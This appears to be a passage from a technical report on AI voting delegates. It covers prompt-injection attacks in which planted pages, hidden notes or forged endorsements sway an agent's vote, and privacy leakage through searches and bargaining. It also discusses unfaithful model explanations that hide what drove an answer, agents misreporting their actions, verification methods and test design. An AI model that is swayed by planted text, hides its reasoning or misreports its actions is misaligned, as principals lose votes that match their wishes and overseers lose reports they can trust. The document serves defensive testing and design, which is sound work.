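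The harder problem is that the summary on the screen may be manipulated. Hossain and colleagues take the summary's facts from a trusted record of what the agent did, so the agent cannot misreport its own actions. But such a record does not show whether a newspaper article is true.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people notice that an attacker has compromised their agent. In one of nine scenarios, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking of job candidates, much as a hidden note in a proposal might change a delegate's recommendation. Among the study's 303 participants, only 8.6% of those who had seen a general warning at the start noticed anything odd. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20.0%. Even with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious, only 25.0% noticed. IT professionals did slightly worse than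 other participants.

Confirmation therefore shows that the principal authorised a vote, but it provides weak evidence that the vote rests on sound information. A better screen would leave less room for persuasive wording. Ordinary code could assemble it from the mandate and the labelled values that the reader component returned. For Measure H, the renter might see:

- her own rule, word for word, that a measure may add at most $10 a month to her rent unless the tenants' union supports it
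- the estimates, which are $13 from a newspaper and $6 from the treasurer's office, and whether the delegate has authenticated each one
- the proposed vote, which is yes, and the fact that it would be no if the newspaper were right
- the date until which she can change the vote

The last item comes from *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' requests, which suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone. The screen could also present the facts first and ask her to choose, instead of recommending an action with an "approve" button. None of these studies tested that design. The screen can still show a false number, so it depends on the earlier checks of where figures come from and how many independent sources agree.

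### Political views in searches and messages

A delegate needs no approval to read, but its searches can reveal private information. In *MosaicLeaks* (2026), Gurung, Gella and colleagues tested research agents on 1,001 tasks, most of which combined private company documents with web searches. An observer who saw only the searches tried to infer what the documents contained. Queries that looked harmless individually revealed private information when combined. Similarly, a delegate that searched for "Measure H effect on tenants", "tenants' union position on Measure H" and "will Measure H raise rents by more than $10" would reveal that its principal probably rents, follows the union and has a limit in mind for rent increases.

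Telling the agents to protect private information had inconsistent effects, and training a model only to complete the tasks made leaks worse. When training also penalised leaks, the share of runs in which a small model revealed something private fell from 34.0% to 6.5%, and its accuracy rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. At least on these tasks, an agent can protect privacy and still do good research.

An observer can infer what a user asked a research agent, and some of the user's traits, without reading the agent's searches. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) tested what an internet provider could infer from seeing only which sites an agent visits and when. Research agents visit 70 to 140 sites per request, which leaves a distinctive trail. From it, the researchers recovered over 73% of the content of users' requests by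 their measure. Across several sessions, they correctly inferred up to 19 of 32 traits of invented users. Such an attacker would look for traits including political ideology. Decoy requests and a narrower choice of sites made the attacks 29% less effective on average.

The Frontier Model Forum describes what security practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. A delegate that researches and bargains has all three. The operator can separate them by collecting one shared set of documents for each measure, using the same searches for every principal. Each delegate then applies its own mandate to that set without contacting any website, so an outside observer learns only that the operator is researching Measure H.

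The shared set gives attackers a single target, and it may omit a source that matters to only a few people. The operator can include statements from every group that its principals commonly name, as long as it collects them for everyone. Any further search that depends on one person's mandate should require her permission.

Messages to other delegates are harder to protect because bargaining requires revealing something about what the principal wants. In *MAGPIE* (2025), explicitly instructing negotiating agents to keep information private lowered the leakage rate by only 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *MNC* (2026) instead puts a reference monitor between agents so that each message contains only what the task needs. For example, an agent arranging a meeting can offer a free time without explaining why its user is busy at others. The renter's delegate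 could likewise oppose a draft without revealing her income or rent.

Even a perfect filter on messages leaves the pattern of offers visible. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) explains that the size and timing of an agent's concessions can reveal its hidden limit, even when cryptography protects that limit. If the renter's delegate accepts every amendment that costs her $9 and refuses every one that costs $11, the other side will soon guess that her limit is about $10. Randomising the concessions can blur the pattern but makes the deal somewhat worse. A principal who wants to keep her limits secret should not let the delegate bargain over them.

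The delegate must meet four requirements even when a tester controls every source and every message from other agents. It must not act outside its published permissions. It must not cast a final vote without its principal's recorded approval of that exact vote. It must not prevent her from cancelling a revocable vote before the deadline. Its outside searches must not differ between two principals who have given no permission for personal searches.

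## Verifying a vote, the software that cast it and the record it leaves

A delegate can stay within its permissions, get its principal's approval and still base its vote on a planted page. Before voting, it can test whether its answer depends on a single source or a particular wording. Cryptography and special hardware can show which software produced the answer, and a log can show afterwards what that software had read. A deceived delegate can still pass most of these checks.

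### Rerunning the question

In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, Hall asks AI companies to build tools that warn users when small changes to a proposal's wording change the recommendation. A delegate can test its sources and model in a similar way. It answers the question again, changing one source or the model each time, and holds back its vote if the answers differ.

Suppose the renter's delegate has read the text of the housing bond, Measure H, and eleven other documents. In one, the newspaper estimates that rents would rise by $13 a month. In another, the treasurer estimates $6. The other nine contain no estimate. The delegate relies on the treasurer's figure, which is within the renter's $10 limit, and drafts a yes vote. It then reruns the question on its saved copies of the documents.

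| Version of the question | Model runs | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve documents | 1 | Yes |
| Without the treasurer's estimate | 1 | No |
| Without each of the other ten sources in turn | 10 | Yes every time |
| With the measure reworded neutrally | 1 | Yes |
| With another developer's model | 1 | No |

Two of the fourteen answers differ from the draft, so the delegate holds back the vote and looks for the causes. The first difference shows that the vote depends on the treasurer's estimate, so the delegate authenticates the estimate by fetching it again from the treasurer's office, and finds the same figure. The dependence itself is not a sign of an attack, because a good estimate should be able to decide the vote.

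The second difference comes from the mandate. The treasurer's $6 is an average over the life of the loan, and the increase would reach $11 in the most expensive year. The first model applied the renter's limit to the average, and the second applied it to the worst year, so the delegate asks the renter which she meant. Both alarms were false in that nobody had attacked, but the second kept the delegate from guessing what the renter wanted.

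The neutral version of the measure leaves out the title, the statement of purpose and any claims about who supports it, and keeps the clauses, amounts and dates. In Hall's Disney test, the neutral version would have dropped the added section on investors' priorities, so comparing the two versions should have shown that section's effect. But a model that rewrites a hostile text has to read it first, and may keep the slant or lose an important clause. The operator could instead prepare one neutral version of each measure, have people check it, and publish it.

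The delegate also checks its draft against the official text. For every claim about what the measure does, the draft must quote the clause it relies on, and ordinary code confirms that the clause appears in the text word for word. This catches invented clauses. A model still has to judge whether the clause supports the claim, and the official text can't confirm forecasts, such as how the measure will affect rents.

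### False alarms and missed attacks

Language models vary between runs, which causes another kind of false alarm. Suppose no single source matters and the model gives its usual answer in 98% of runs. All fourteen runs then agree with probability 0.98¹⁴, or about 75%, so the delegate would needlessly hold about one vote in four. The delegate can reduce these false alarms by running each version several times and taking the majority answer.

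| Runs per version | Total runs | False alarms if the usual answer comes up 98% of the time | False alarms if it comes up 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 25% | 77% |
| 3 | 42 | 1.6% | 33% |
| 5 | 70 | 0.1% | 11% |

At ten cents a run, three runs per version would cost $4.20 a measure. That is reasonable for a few ballot measures a year but expensive for a DAO member who faces new proposals every week. A delegate that reads each source alone and counts the answers in code can do most of the check almost for free, because it only has to repeat the count without the source in question. The last column describes a question on which the model's answers are split, so holding back the vote may be the right outcome there.

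Removing one source at a time misses coordinated sources. If three planted pages make the same false claim, removing any one leaves two that still support it. The delegate should therefore also remove all the pages one owner controls, and all the pages that make the claim the vote depends on. Trying every pair of the eleven sources would add 55 versions.

Agreement between two developers' models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same text can deceive both. The misleading documents that Zhu and colleagues planted worked on agents running on models from three developers. An attack that deceives each of two models 30% of the time deceives both 9% of the time if their failures are independent, and 30% of the time if they fail on the same cases. Hall recommends treating AI as one adviser among many, and consulting a second model only partly meets that recommendation.

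An attacker may also want the delegate to delay its vote, since a vote that misses the deadline doesn't count. The delegate should run the check several days early and send its principal the draft, the answer that differed and the source that caused the difference.

### Why a written explanation is weak evidence

A model's explanation of why it chose yes can leave out what changed its answer, though asking for one would take less work.

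*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives a condition for a complete explanation. Let P be the model's input, C its written reasoning and A its answer. The reasoning is complete if

I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

Under this condition, someone who has read the reasoning would learn almost nothing more about the answer from the input. A misleading hint in the input breaks the condition if it changes the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

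*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on exam questions with misleading hints. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to, its private reasoning and its visible answer treated the hint differently. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. A principal who reads only the visible answer could therefore see an argument about costs when a false endorsement had decided the vote.

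These were exam questions, and the results may differ for votes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. The reasoning affected the answer much more on some tasks than on others.

Reruns avoid this problem because they show how changing the input affects the vote. The explanation is still useful as a list of claims to check.

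### Signed instructions and attested hardware

The attackers considered so far write what the delegate reads. The operator could also cheat, by running a cheaper model than it advertises or adding a secret instruction for some principals. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that users today can't check which model answered them. A routing service may have substituted another model to save money, or an attacker may have altered the reply in transit.

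Signatures protect the instructions. In the system that Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, propose, software signs the user's request and every instruction that the agent derives from it. Each derived instruction carries the signature of the one it came from and inherits its limits:

allowed(new) = allowed(parent) ∩ allowed(tool) ∩ allowed(organisation)

denied(new) = denied(parent) ∪ denied(tool) ∪ denied(organisation)

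Permissions can therefore only shrink along the chain. If the mandate forbids sending the renter's profile to anyone, no later instruction can lift the ban. For a delegate, the principal should sign the mandate with a key on her own device, because an operator that held the key could sign a false mandate.

Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system caught every attack in six categories and added 1.8% overhead, but they give few details of the tests. They also acknowledge that it doesn't verify intent or stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately has, such as permission to vote on Measure H.

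Remote attestation provides hardware evidence of which program ran. As *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, the processor measures the software loaded at launch and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model supplies its own report. The renter's app can compare these measurements with those of a version that the operator has published and outside experts have examined. The hardware also encrypts the machine's memory, which hides the mandate from the company that hosts the machine.

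*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead of attestation at under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. The same survey notes that manufacturers achieved this partly by giving up resistance to physical attacks. A dishonest operator with its own machines has access to the memory hardware. According to *πCreds* (2026), researchers have shown that an attacker with that access can extract the signing key, which makes the attestation worthless.

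### Proofs that a particular model ran

A cryptographic proof of execution removes the need to trust the hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that binds it to one set of model weights. For each answer, the server then computes a proof that those weights produce the given output from the given input. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights.

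Such proofs were impractical for large models until recently. The fastest system that Xia and colleagues reviewed for a 13-billion-parameter model took almost 15 minutes per answer. Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents one and compares it with the other, Anthropic's FlashProve. The overhead figure for FlashProve comes from *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives nearly the same range, 70 to 95 times.

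| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion parameters) | Llama 4 Maverick (401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion) |
| Speed on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 111 tokens a second, in batches |
| Time compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times | 71 to 93 times |
| Size of a proof | 135 MiB | 19 MB |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| What a proof covers | The whole reply, including random choices | By default, one token |

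A delegate that reads twelve documents needs a long input. Sable took 398 seconds to prove 16,384 tokens, which costs about 28 cents at the GPU price Solberg uses. Proving all 42 runs of the check on Measure H at that length would take about 4.6 hours and cost about $12, so an operator might prove only the run that decided the vote.

Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic can give slightly different results on different runs. The most likely token differed between Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B and the standard model at 13.7% of positions in a test text. Sable's versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests. An operator should therefore test the delegate on the whole-number version.

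FlashProve proves one token by default, which may suit a delegate well. If ordinary code puts the mandate and the labelled values from the reader into a short final question, the answer can be a single token. The question would have to fit within the 1,024 tokens FlashProve handles at a time. The proof would not cover the earlier steps, in which the model read the sources.

Song's FlashProve-Next, a separate system despite its name, checks random samples of an ordinary model's computation. At its default settings, it may accept a reply in which the operator replaced just under half of the tokens. The checks are enough to catch an operator who runs a cheaper model throughout, but they would not reliably catch one who runs the right model in full and then changes "no" to "yes". Song says the system does not protect against such small changes.

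Xia and colleagues describe an approach that takes less computation, in which everyone accepts a result unless a challenger reruns the model and disputes it within a set period. This needs at least one honest challenger. To check a delegate's vote, the challenger would also need to see the mandate, so the method suits principals whose mandates are public.

None of these methods shows whether the sources deceived the model. Suppose the delegate believes a forged statement that the tenants' union supports Measure H, and votes yes. The vote is wrong even though the renter's signature on the mandate is genuine, the attestation matches the published software, and the proof correctly shows that the published model produced "yes" from that input. Song states that the system does not guarantee the truth of outside information.

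### A record the principal can follow

If the renter later learns that the statement was forged, she needs to find out which of her votes relied on it. The delegate's log should therefore contain:

- the version of the mandate it used, with her signature
- a saved copy of every source, with its provenance label and the time the delegate fetched it
- the exact version of the model
- the values that the reader returned, and every trust upgrade that let one of them affect the vote
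- the results of the reruns, and her approval where the vote needed it

Algithami proposes the Policy Decision Record, a standard format for one part of this, which would let auditors check how a system enforced its rules. With the full log, the renter could trace the vote to the supposed endorsement and the endorsement to a saved page. An auditor could also rerun the decision on the saved documents, if the operator has kept the model after its developer retired it.

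Rajagopalan and Rao make such a log tamper-evident with a hash chain. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Each new entry's fingerprint depends on the one before:

H(new) = SHA-256(H(old) ‖ signature ‖ result)

The symbol ‖ means the software joins the items. If someone alters an old entry, every later fingerprint changes. An operator who controls the log could recalculate them all, so the renter's own device should keep the latest fingerprint after each vote.

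The chain shows that nobody has changed the log since then, but not whether an entry was true when the software wrote it or why the model answered as it did.

### Receipts and the secret ballot

A record that convinces the renter that her delegate voted yes can also convince someone who paid her for that vote. Benaloh and Tuinstra described this problem for electronic elections in *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections* (1994). Many designs publish each vote in encrypted form so that voters can check that the system recorded theirs. The encryption has to include a random number r, because otherwise anyone could encrypt "yes" and "no" and see which one matched:

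c = Enc(vote, r)

If a voter reveals r, a vote buyer can encrypt "yes" with the same number and compare the result with the published c. The random number then serves as a receipt. In a receipt-free election, voters can't prove how they voted even if they want to. Benaloh and Tuinstra achieved this using a physical voting booth.

A delegate's log is a much more detailed receipt, containing the vote, the evidence and the renter's approval. Execution proofs would make it even more convincing. A buyer could pay the renter to sign a mandate that favours Measure H, then ask for proof that the approved software applied that mandate and voted yes. The log and proofs that protect her from a dishonest operator would therefore also let the buyer confirm that she voted as agreed.

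In *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (2005), Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson considered stronger pressure, where a coercer can order a voter to abstain, vote at random or hand over her voting credentials. In their scheme, each voter receives a secret credential when she registers and can make a fake one that looks the same to a coercer. She gives the coercer the fake and votes with the real one when she is alone. Election officials discard votes cast with fake credentials without revealing which ones they discarded.

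A renter under pressure could similarly let the coercer watch a delegate vote with a fake credential, then cast her own vote with the real one. The delegate must have no information that its credential is fake, or the coercer could find it in the log. She also needs a private moment to vote and a registration that the coercer cannot observe. In the original scheme, the work of counting grows with the square of the number of votes, which is a serious burden in a large election.

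Secret ballots are simpler to handle if the delegate only recommends a vote and the renter casts it in a booth. The log then ends with the recommendation, so a vote buyer who reads the log can't tell whether she followed the advice. This does not help where she votes by post or on her phone, because a buyer can watch her do it.

The operator can also authenticate each log entry with a secret key that it shares with the renter, so that only she can be sure the entries are genuine. She knows that she did not forge them, but a vote buyer can't rule that out. For the same reason, she couldn't use the log to prove the operator's misconduct in court. A publicly checkable proof of the final vote would undo the protection against vote buying.

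Shareholder and DAO votes raise less of a conflict because many are already public. Large US investment funds publish their votes once a year, and most DAOs publish each vote beside the voter's blockchain address, although many collect the votes outside the blockchain. A delegate's log adds the reasons, which helps a fund's clients check that the fund followed its stated policy. Public votes are still easy to buy. If a DAO records votes on a blockchain, a program can pay token holders automatically once their votes appear. Funds and DAO members should wait until voting closes before publishing the log, because a proposal's author could use a detailed mandate to work out which arguments to write.

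A tester must be able to use the log of any vote or recommendation to recover the mandate, sources, model version and rerun results behind it. Every disagreement between reruns must be resolved. For secret ballots, a tester plays the vote buyer and receives everything the principal can hand over. The tester must then be unable to tell whether the principal voted as agreed or only pretended to.

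## Designing a test: paired runs, measures and sample sizes

A laboratory or election authority can test a delegate by having it vote on a measure, then vote again after one change to what it reads. The hard parts are keeping false content off the real web, deciding which changes should change the vote, and testing enough separate measures to detect rare failures.

### A closed copy of the web

GEOSTORM, the software that Zhang and colleagues built to test their WARP attack, is a good starting point. It is a wrapper that forwards a research agent's queries to a real search engine and compares the address of each result with a list of target pages. If one matches, the wrapper adds the attack text to the end of what the search engine returned for that page, without changing the real page. It then passes all the results to the agent.

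The wrapper adds the attack text only when the search returns a target page, so testers can't overstate the attack's reach. Placing the text at the end of the page also disadvantages the attacker, because some agents cut long pages short. To check that the attack was not tailored to particular questions, the researchers showed only 80% of the questions on each topic to the model that wrote the text.

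GEOSTORM records separately whether the altered text reached the agent and whether it affected the report:

Pr(mention) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(mention | exposure)

For Co-STORM, one of the agents tested, this was 60.6% × 50.6%, or 30.7%. A test of delegates should split the rate of changed votes into the same two factors, because a low rate might mean that the delegate resists the text or just that its searches rarely find it. An attacker can increase exposure by altering more pages. For another agent, STORM, altering three pages instead of one raised exposure from 76.2% to 87.5%.

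GEOSTORM still relies on a live search engine, whose results change from day to day. Luo and colleagues call for frozen snapshots of the web, with a replaceable ranking program and a standard way to insert attacks. To build a snapshot, testers could run several delegates on each measure without an attack, save every page and search result the delegates request, add the official documents, and disconnect the system from the internet. A mock ballot portal would record the votes.

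The copy has to be large enough because agenda seeding worked better on thinly covered topics. A copy that leaves out half the coverage of a measure would probably overstate the danger. HAE-GEO, an existing test of search agents that Luo and colleagues describe, uses 72,039 clean pages. Testers should also count how often a delegate requests a page that the copy lacks.

Commercial research products run their searches on the companies' own servers, where GEOSTORM can't intercept them. Testing a commercial delegate therefore requires its developer to connect it to the closed copy.

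### Real proposals and recorded votes

Each test case combines one real proposal with one principal, who records her own vote before the delegate sees the proposal. The Stanford class described earlier did this with ten shareholder proposals.

Existing voting records are a weaker substitute. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) points out that asset managers typically vote for fund investors with little direct input from them, so a fund's record doesn't show what any investor wanted. Matching an adviser's published policy is also a different task from representing a person, though it allows much larger samples. *Can AI Be an Unbiased Proxy Advisor?*, from the corporate governance institute ECGI, reports that an AI model given the proposal and the relevant ISS guideline agreed with ISS on about 74% of more than 5,000 shareholder proposals. Hall's model agreed on 32 of 35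 proposals, or about 91%. Even if Hall had not tuned the instructions, a result from so small a sample would be compatible with a true rate from about 78% to 97%.

The mix of precise and vague mandates affects the results. In the ECGI study, agreement was higher where the guideline was explicit than where it left room for judgment. Vague instructions may also make attacks easier. In banking tasks from *AutoDojo* (2026), a test that generates its own injections, attacks on an undefended Gemini-2.5-Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the action open and 13.9% when the user specified it fully. A test that used only precise mandates would therefore make a delegate look more accurate and more secure than it would be for most people.

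The proposals should be newer than the model's training data, which might otherwise include the result or a prominent endorsement. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing products. Testers could also invent some proposals, but principals may have less settled views on a proposal that affects nobody.

Principals can also supply the test cases for responsiveness. The testers remove one genuine document, such as the treasurer's cost estimate, from the material on a measure. The principal reads the rest and votes, then reads the missing document and votes again. If she changes her vote, the delegate should change its vote when it receives the same document. This requires many principals because only changed votes provide usable cases. If people change their votes in one case in ten, testers need 1,000 pairs of votes to get 100 usable cases.

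The principals should vote again on some of the proposals a few weeks later, without new documents. If they agree with their own earlier votes only 90% of the time, a delegate that matches 88% of those votes is close to the practical limit.

### Three sets of runs

For each case, the testers keep the model, mandate, proposal and closed web fixed and run the delegate under three conditions.

| Condition | Change to the sources | What the delegate should do |
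|---|---|---|
| Clean, at least five runs | None | Vote as the principal did |
| Irrelevant addition | A hidden order, praise, a false endorsement or a similar text | Vote as in the clean runs |
| Genuine new evidence | The document that the testers had removed | Change its vote if the principal changed hers |

The clean runs come first because a model can change its answer without any attack. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Hall does not report repeating the clean runs, so chance might explain part of the two attacks' apparent effect.

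Pairing removes differences between measures from the comparison. Some measures are close calls for a given principal and others are not, so comparing attacked runs on one set of measures with clean runs on another would confuse the attack's effect with the difficulty of the measures. In their 3,520 runs, Luo and colleagues also reused the model's earlier outputs until the first attack page appeared, so the paired runs were identical up to that point. The rest of each run could still vary by chance.

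Two checks show whether the test itself works. The first compares two sets of runs of the same unaltered model, where the test should find no difference. The second uses a change with a known effect. For delegates, the testers could attack a deliberately weak delegate that they know the text can sway. If the test finds no change in that delegate's vote, finding no change in the real delegate's vote is weak evidence that it resists the attack. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study by Kaplan that used both checks to measure how more efficient ways of running a model affect the quality of its output.

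### Who decides what is irrelevant

Qu and colleagues call an addition irrelevant if it would not change a correct reasoner's answer, so someone has to decide what a correct reasoner would answer. The principals can't read every variant of every attack, and the delegate's developer has an interest in the result.

A workable panel would have two raters from each of two opposed political camps. Each rater sees the mandate, the measure, the existing sources and the addition, but not how the delegate voted. Fact-checkers first mark any false claims. The raters then decide whether the addition should change the vote of someone with that mandate, regardless of their own views on the measure. The testers count an addition as irrelevant only if all four raters agree.

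Some texts will divide the panel. If a report says that a property developer paid for the Measure H campaign, one camp may see it as evidence of who benefits and the other as a smear. Testers should keep disputed texts in the test, since they include some of the most politically important cases, and report the results on them separately, broken down by camp.

Zhu and colleagues show how to check an automated judge against people. Two annotators who could not see the judge model's decisions read 300 reports and decided whether each endorsed a given false conclusion. The model agreed with their final labels 99.7% of the time. Agreement on relevance should be much lower, because relevance is harder to judge.

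Each irrelevant addition also needs a matching one that supports the other side. Suppose additions change 9% of votes when they favour Measure H and 1% when they oppose it. The average is 5%, but if campaigns on both sides used these texts, votes would still shift towards the measure. Gudiño and colleagues looked for this kind of imbalance by matching policy questions to the parties' 2024 manifestos.

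### The measures

A run can end in yes, no or no vote. In the formulas below, N is the number of cases. For each case, p is the principal's own vote and v is the delegate's vote in a clean run. The delegate's vote in a second identical run is v′, and its vote after an irrelevant addition is v(δ). After genuine new evidence, the principal's vote is p(e) and the delegate's is v(e). The symbol # stands for "the number of cases in which".

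**Match on clean sources** is the share of cases in which the delegate votes as its principal did:

match = #(v = p) / N

**Flip rate** is the share of votes that change after an irrelevant addition, minus the share that change anyway:

flip rate = #(v(δ) ≠ v) / N − #(v′ ≠ v) / N

The rate should include changes the attacker did not intend, since a lost vote can be as useful to an attacker as a reversed one. Gudiño and colleagues also count unintended changes, but only in cases that the model answered correctly without the attack. This separates the attack's effect from the model's ordinary errors, but leaves out the cases that are hardest for the model. For a delegate, testers should report the rate with and without this restriction.

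**Responsiveness** covers only cases in which the new evidence changed the principal's vote and the delegate had started from her first vote:

responsiveness = #(v(e) = p(e)) / #(p(e) ≠ p and v = p), counting only those cases in the numerator

**Unauthorised actions** are anything outside the delegate's published permissions:

unauthorised-action rate = attacked sessions with at least one such action / all attacked sessions

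The testers should take these measures from the closed system's logs, not from the delegate's own description of what it did. They should also report attempts separately from completed actions, because an attempt that failed because of a wrong address might succeed next time.

**Memory effect** needs two sessions. In the first, the delegate researches a measure with or without a hostile page. In the second, it votes on a different measure, and the page is gone. If w is its later vote after a clean first session, w′ is the same for a second clean history, and w(δ) is its later vote after a hostile one, then

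memory effect = #(w(δ) ≠ w) / N − #(w′ ≠ w) / N

The second measure should cover a related topic in some cases and an unrelated topic in others, because planted memories mostly resurface on related topics.

**False alarms** are clean cases in which the delegate reports an attack, discards a genuine source as hostile, or withholds a vote that its mandate settles:

false-alarm rate = clean cases with a false alarm / clean cases in which the mandate settles the vote

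The flip rate means little without a measure of responsiveness, because a delegate that ignores everything it reads has a flip rate of zero. Luo and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they told their agents to distrust claims that few sources supported. The attacker's product became the top pick in 8.8% of runs, down from 20.0%. But the agents gave no top pick in 22.5% of attacked runs and 12.5% of clean ones, and they chose the best product less often than before, even under attack. Test reports should show flip rate and responsiveness separately, side by side, because a combined score would hide this trade-off.

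An agent can also look secure because it fails to act. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the default instructions, partly because the agent often put off payments whose details were unclear. For the main test, the researchers told the agent that it had enough information to act. A delegate should sometimes put off a vote and ask its principal, so testers need to record whether each delay was justified.

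Failed runs need a rule too, and existing studies differ. Zhu and colleagues reran them, while Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, counted them as wrong answers. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) treated undefined decisions as missing. For a delegate, a crash before the deadline is a lost vote, so it should count as "no vote" unless the test equipment caused it. If such crashes were rerun or dropped, an attack that makes the delegate crash would disappear from the results.

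### How many trials are enough

Suppose a delegate takes no unauthorised action in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate were 1%, a clean record of this length would occur with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, after n trials without a failure, the highest plausible rate p solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

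Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about ten times as many trials, and more if any of them fail.

| Failures observed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |

Testers should fix the number of trials in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if they keep adding trials until the result looks good. The limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, not to an attacker who keeps rewriting a text until it works.

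Each independent trial needs a new proposal with its own sources and attack. Running one proposal 300 times mostly shows how the delegate handles that proposal. If the delegate's mandate firmly settles that proposal, all 300 runs may succeed even though the delegate would fail on the next one. Rewording a proposal or reordering its sources doesn't make it a new trial. Random reordering expanded the data behind the study by Gudiño and colleagues from 301 prompts to 6,020, but the data still covered the same 301 questions.

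Statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks and not between runs of the same task. With n proposals and T runs of each, the number of independent trials that the results are worth is roughly

effective trials = nT / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

On one set of agent tasks, Mustahsan and colleagues measured correlations (ρ) of 0.30 to 0.77 between runs of the same task. If a test runs each of 30 proposals ten times and ρ is 0.6, the 300 runs provide about as much information as 47 independent trials. If no run fails, the highest plausible failure rate is therefore about 6%, rather than the 1% it would be if all 300 runs were independent. But ρ can't be estimated from results with no failures, so a cautious tester would count only the 30 proposals, which raises the limit to nearly 10%.

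For a fixed budget of runs, more proposals are therefore better than more repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues write the variance of an average score as

Var = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² is the variance between runs of one task. With 400 runs in total, the second term is the same however the testers divide them, but the first shrinks as n grows. If σ_b² is five times σ_w², using 100 tasks with four runs each gives a standard error 68% lower than using ten tasks with 40 runs each. A few repeats are still necessary to measure the delegate's own variation.

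Ignoring this makes results look more precise than they are. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. The usual remedy is to calculate uncertainty by resampling whole proposals, keeping each proposal's runs together. If several measures come from the same sponsor or ballot, the testers should also check whether their results are correlated. *OpenGameEval* (2026) found almost no correlation within a game world among 84 programming tasks that shared 11 worlds.

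The supply of real proposals limits the size of the test. California's November 2024 ballot had ten statewide propositions, so a sample of 299 would need measures from many places or years. Shareholder proposals are more plentiful. ECGI's sample has more than 5,000, enough even for the 0.1% limit, but it ends in 2021, so many of the outcomes may be in current models' training data. An authority that tests only ballot measures will probably have to accept a limit of around 1%.

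### Two delegates compared

All the figures in this example are invented. Two delegates each vote on the same 200 measures, with a different principal for each measure. Another 100 cases test responsiveness. To keep the arithmetic simple, the comparison uses two of the clean runs and one attacked run per case.

| | Delegate A | Delegate B |
|---|---|---|
| Match on clean sources | 156 of 200 (78%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
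| Vote differs between two clean runs | 8 of 200 (4%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Vote differs after an irrelevant addition | 12 of 200 (6%) | 34 of 200 (17%) |
| Flip rate | 2% | 14% |
| Responsiveness | 31 of 100 (31%) | 84 of 100 (84%) |
| Memory effect | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Sessions with unauthorised actions | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| False alarms | 28 of 200 (14%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |

Delegate A misses more than two-thirds of the evidence that changed its principal's mind, but it would look much safer than B if the testers published only the flip rate. In 100 votes with an attack and another 100 with decisive new evidence, A would get about 71 wrong (2 from attacks and 69 from missed evidence) and B about 30 (14 and 16). A would make fewer errors than B only if attacks were more than about 4.4 times as common as decisive evidence. These totals weight all errors equally, but errors from attacks can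 do more harm because an attacker can concentrate on close votes and push every delegate in the same direction. A flip rate of 14%, like B's, is therefore too high for a delegate that casts final votes, however well it responds to evidence.

To check that the difference in changed votes is not due to chance, the testers can use McNemar's test, which looks only at cases where the two delegates differ. Suppose the irrelevant addition changed both delegates' votes in seven cases, only A's in five and only B's in 27. The test statistic is

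χ² = (|5 − 27| − 1)² / (5 + 27) = 13.8

If the delegates were equally vulnerable, a value this large would occur about twice in 10,000 tests. The calculation requires one result per measure. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* rejects the same test for its own pooled results because they include repeated cases.

The estimate for A alone is much less certain. If three of its cases changed both between clean runs and after the addition, the 95% interval for its flip rate runs from about −2% to 6%. Irrelevant text might have no effect on A, or it might change one vote in 17. Narrowing the interval to ±2 percentage points would take about 670 measures. The rate of unauthorised actions could also still be as high as 1.5%, even though none occurred in 200 sessions.

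### What existing benchmarks cover

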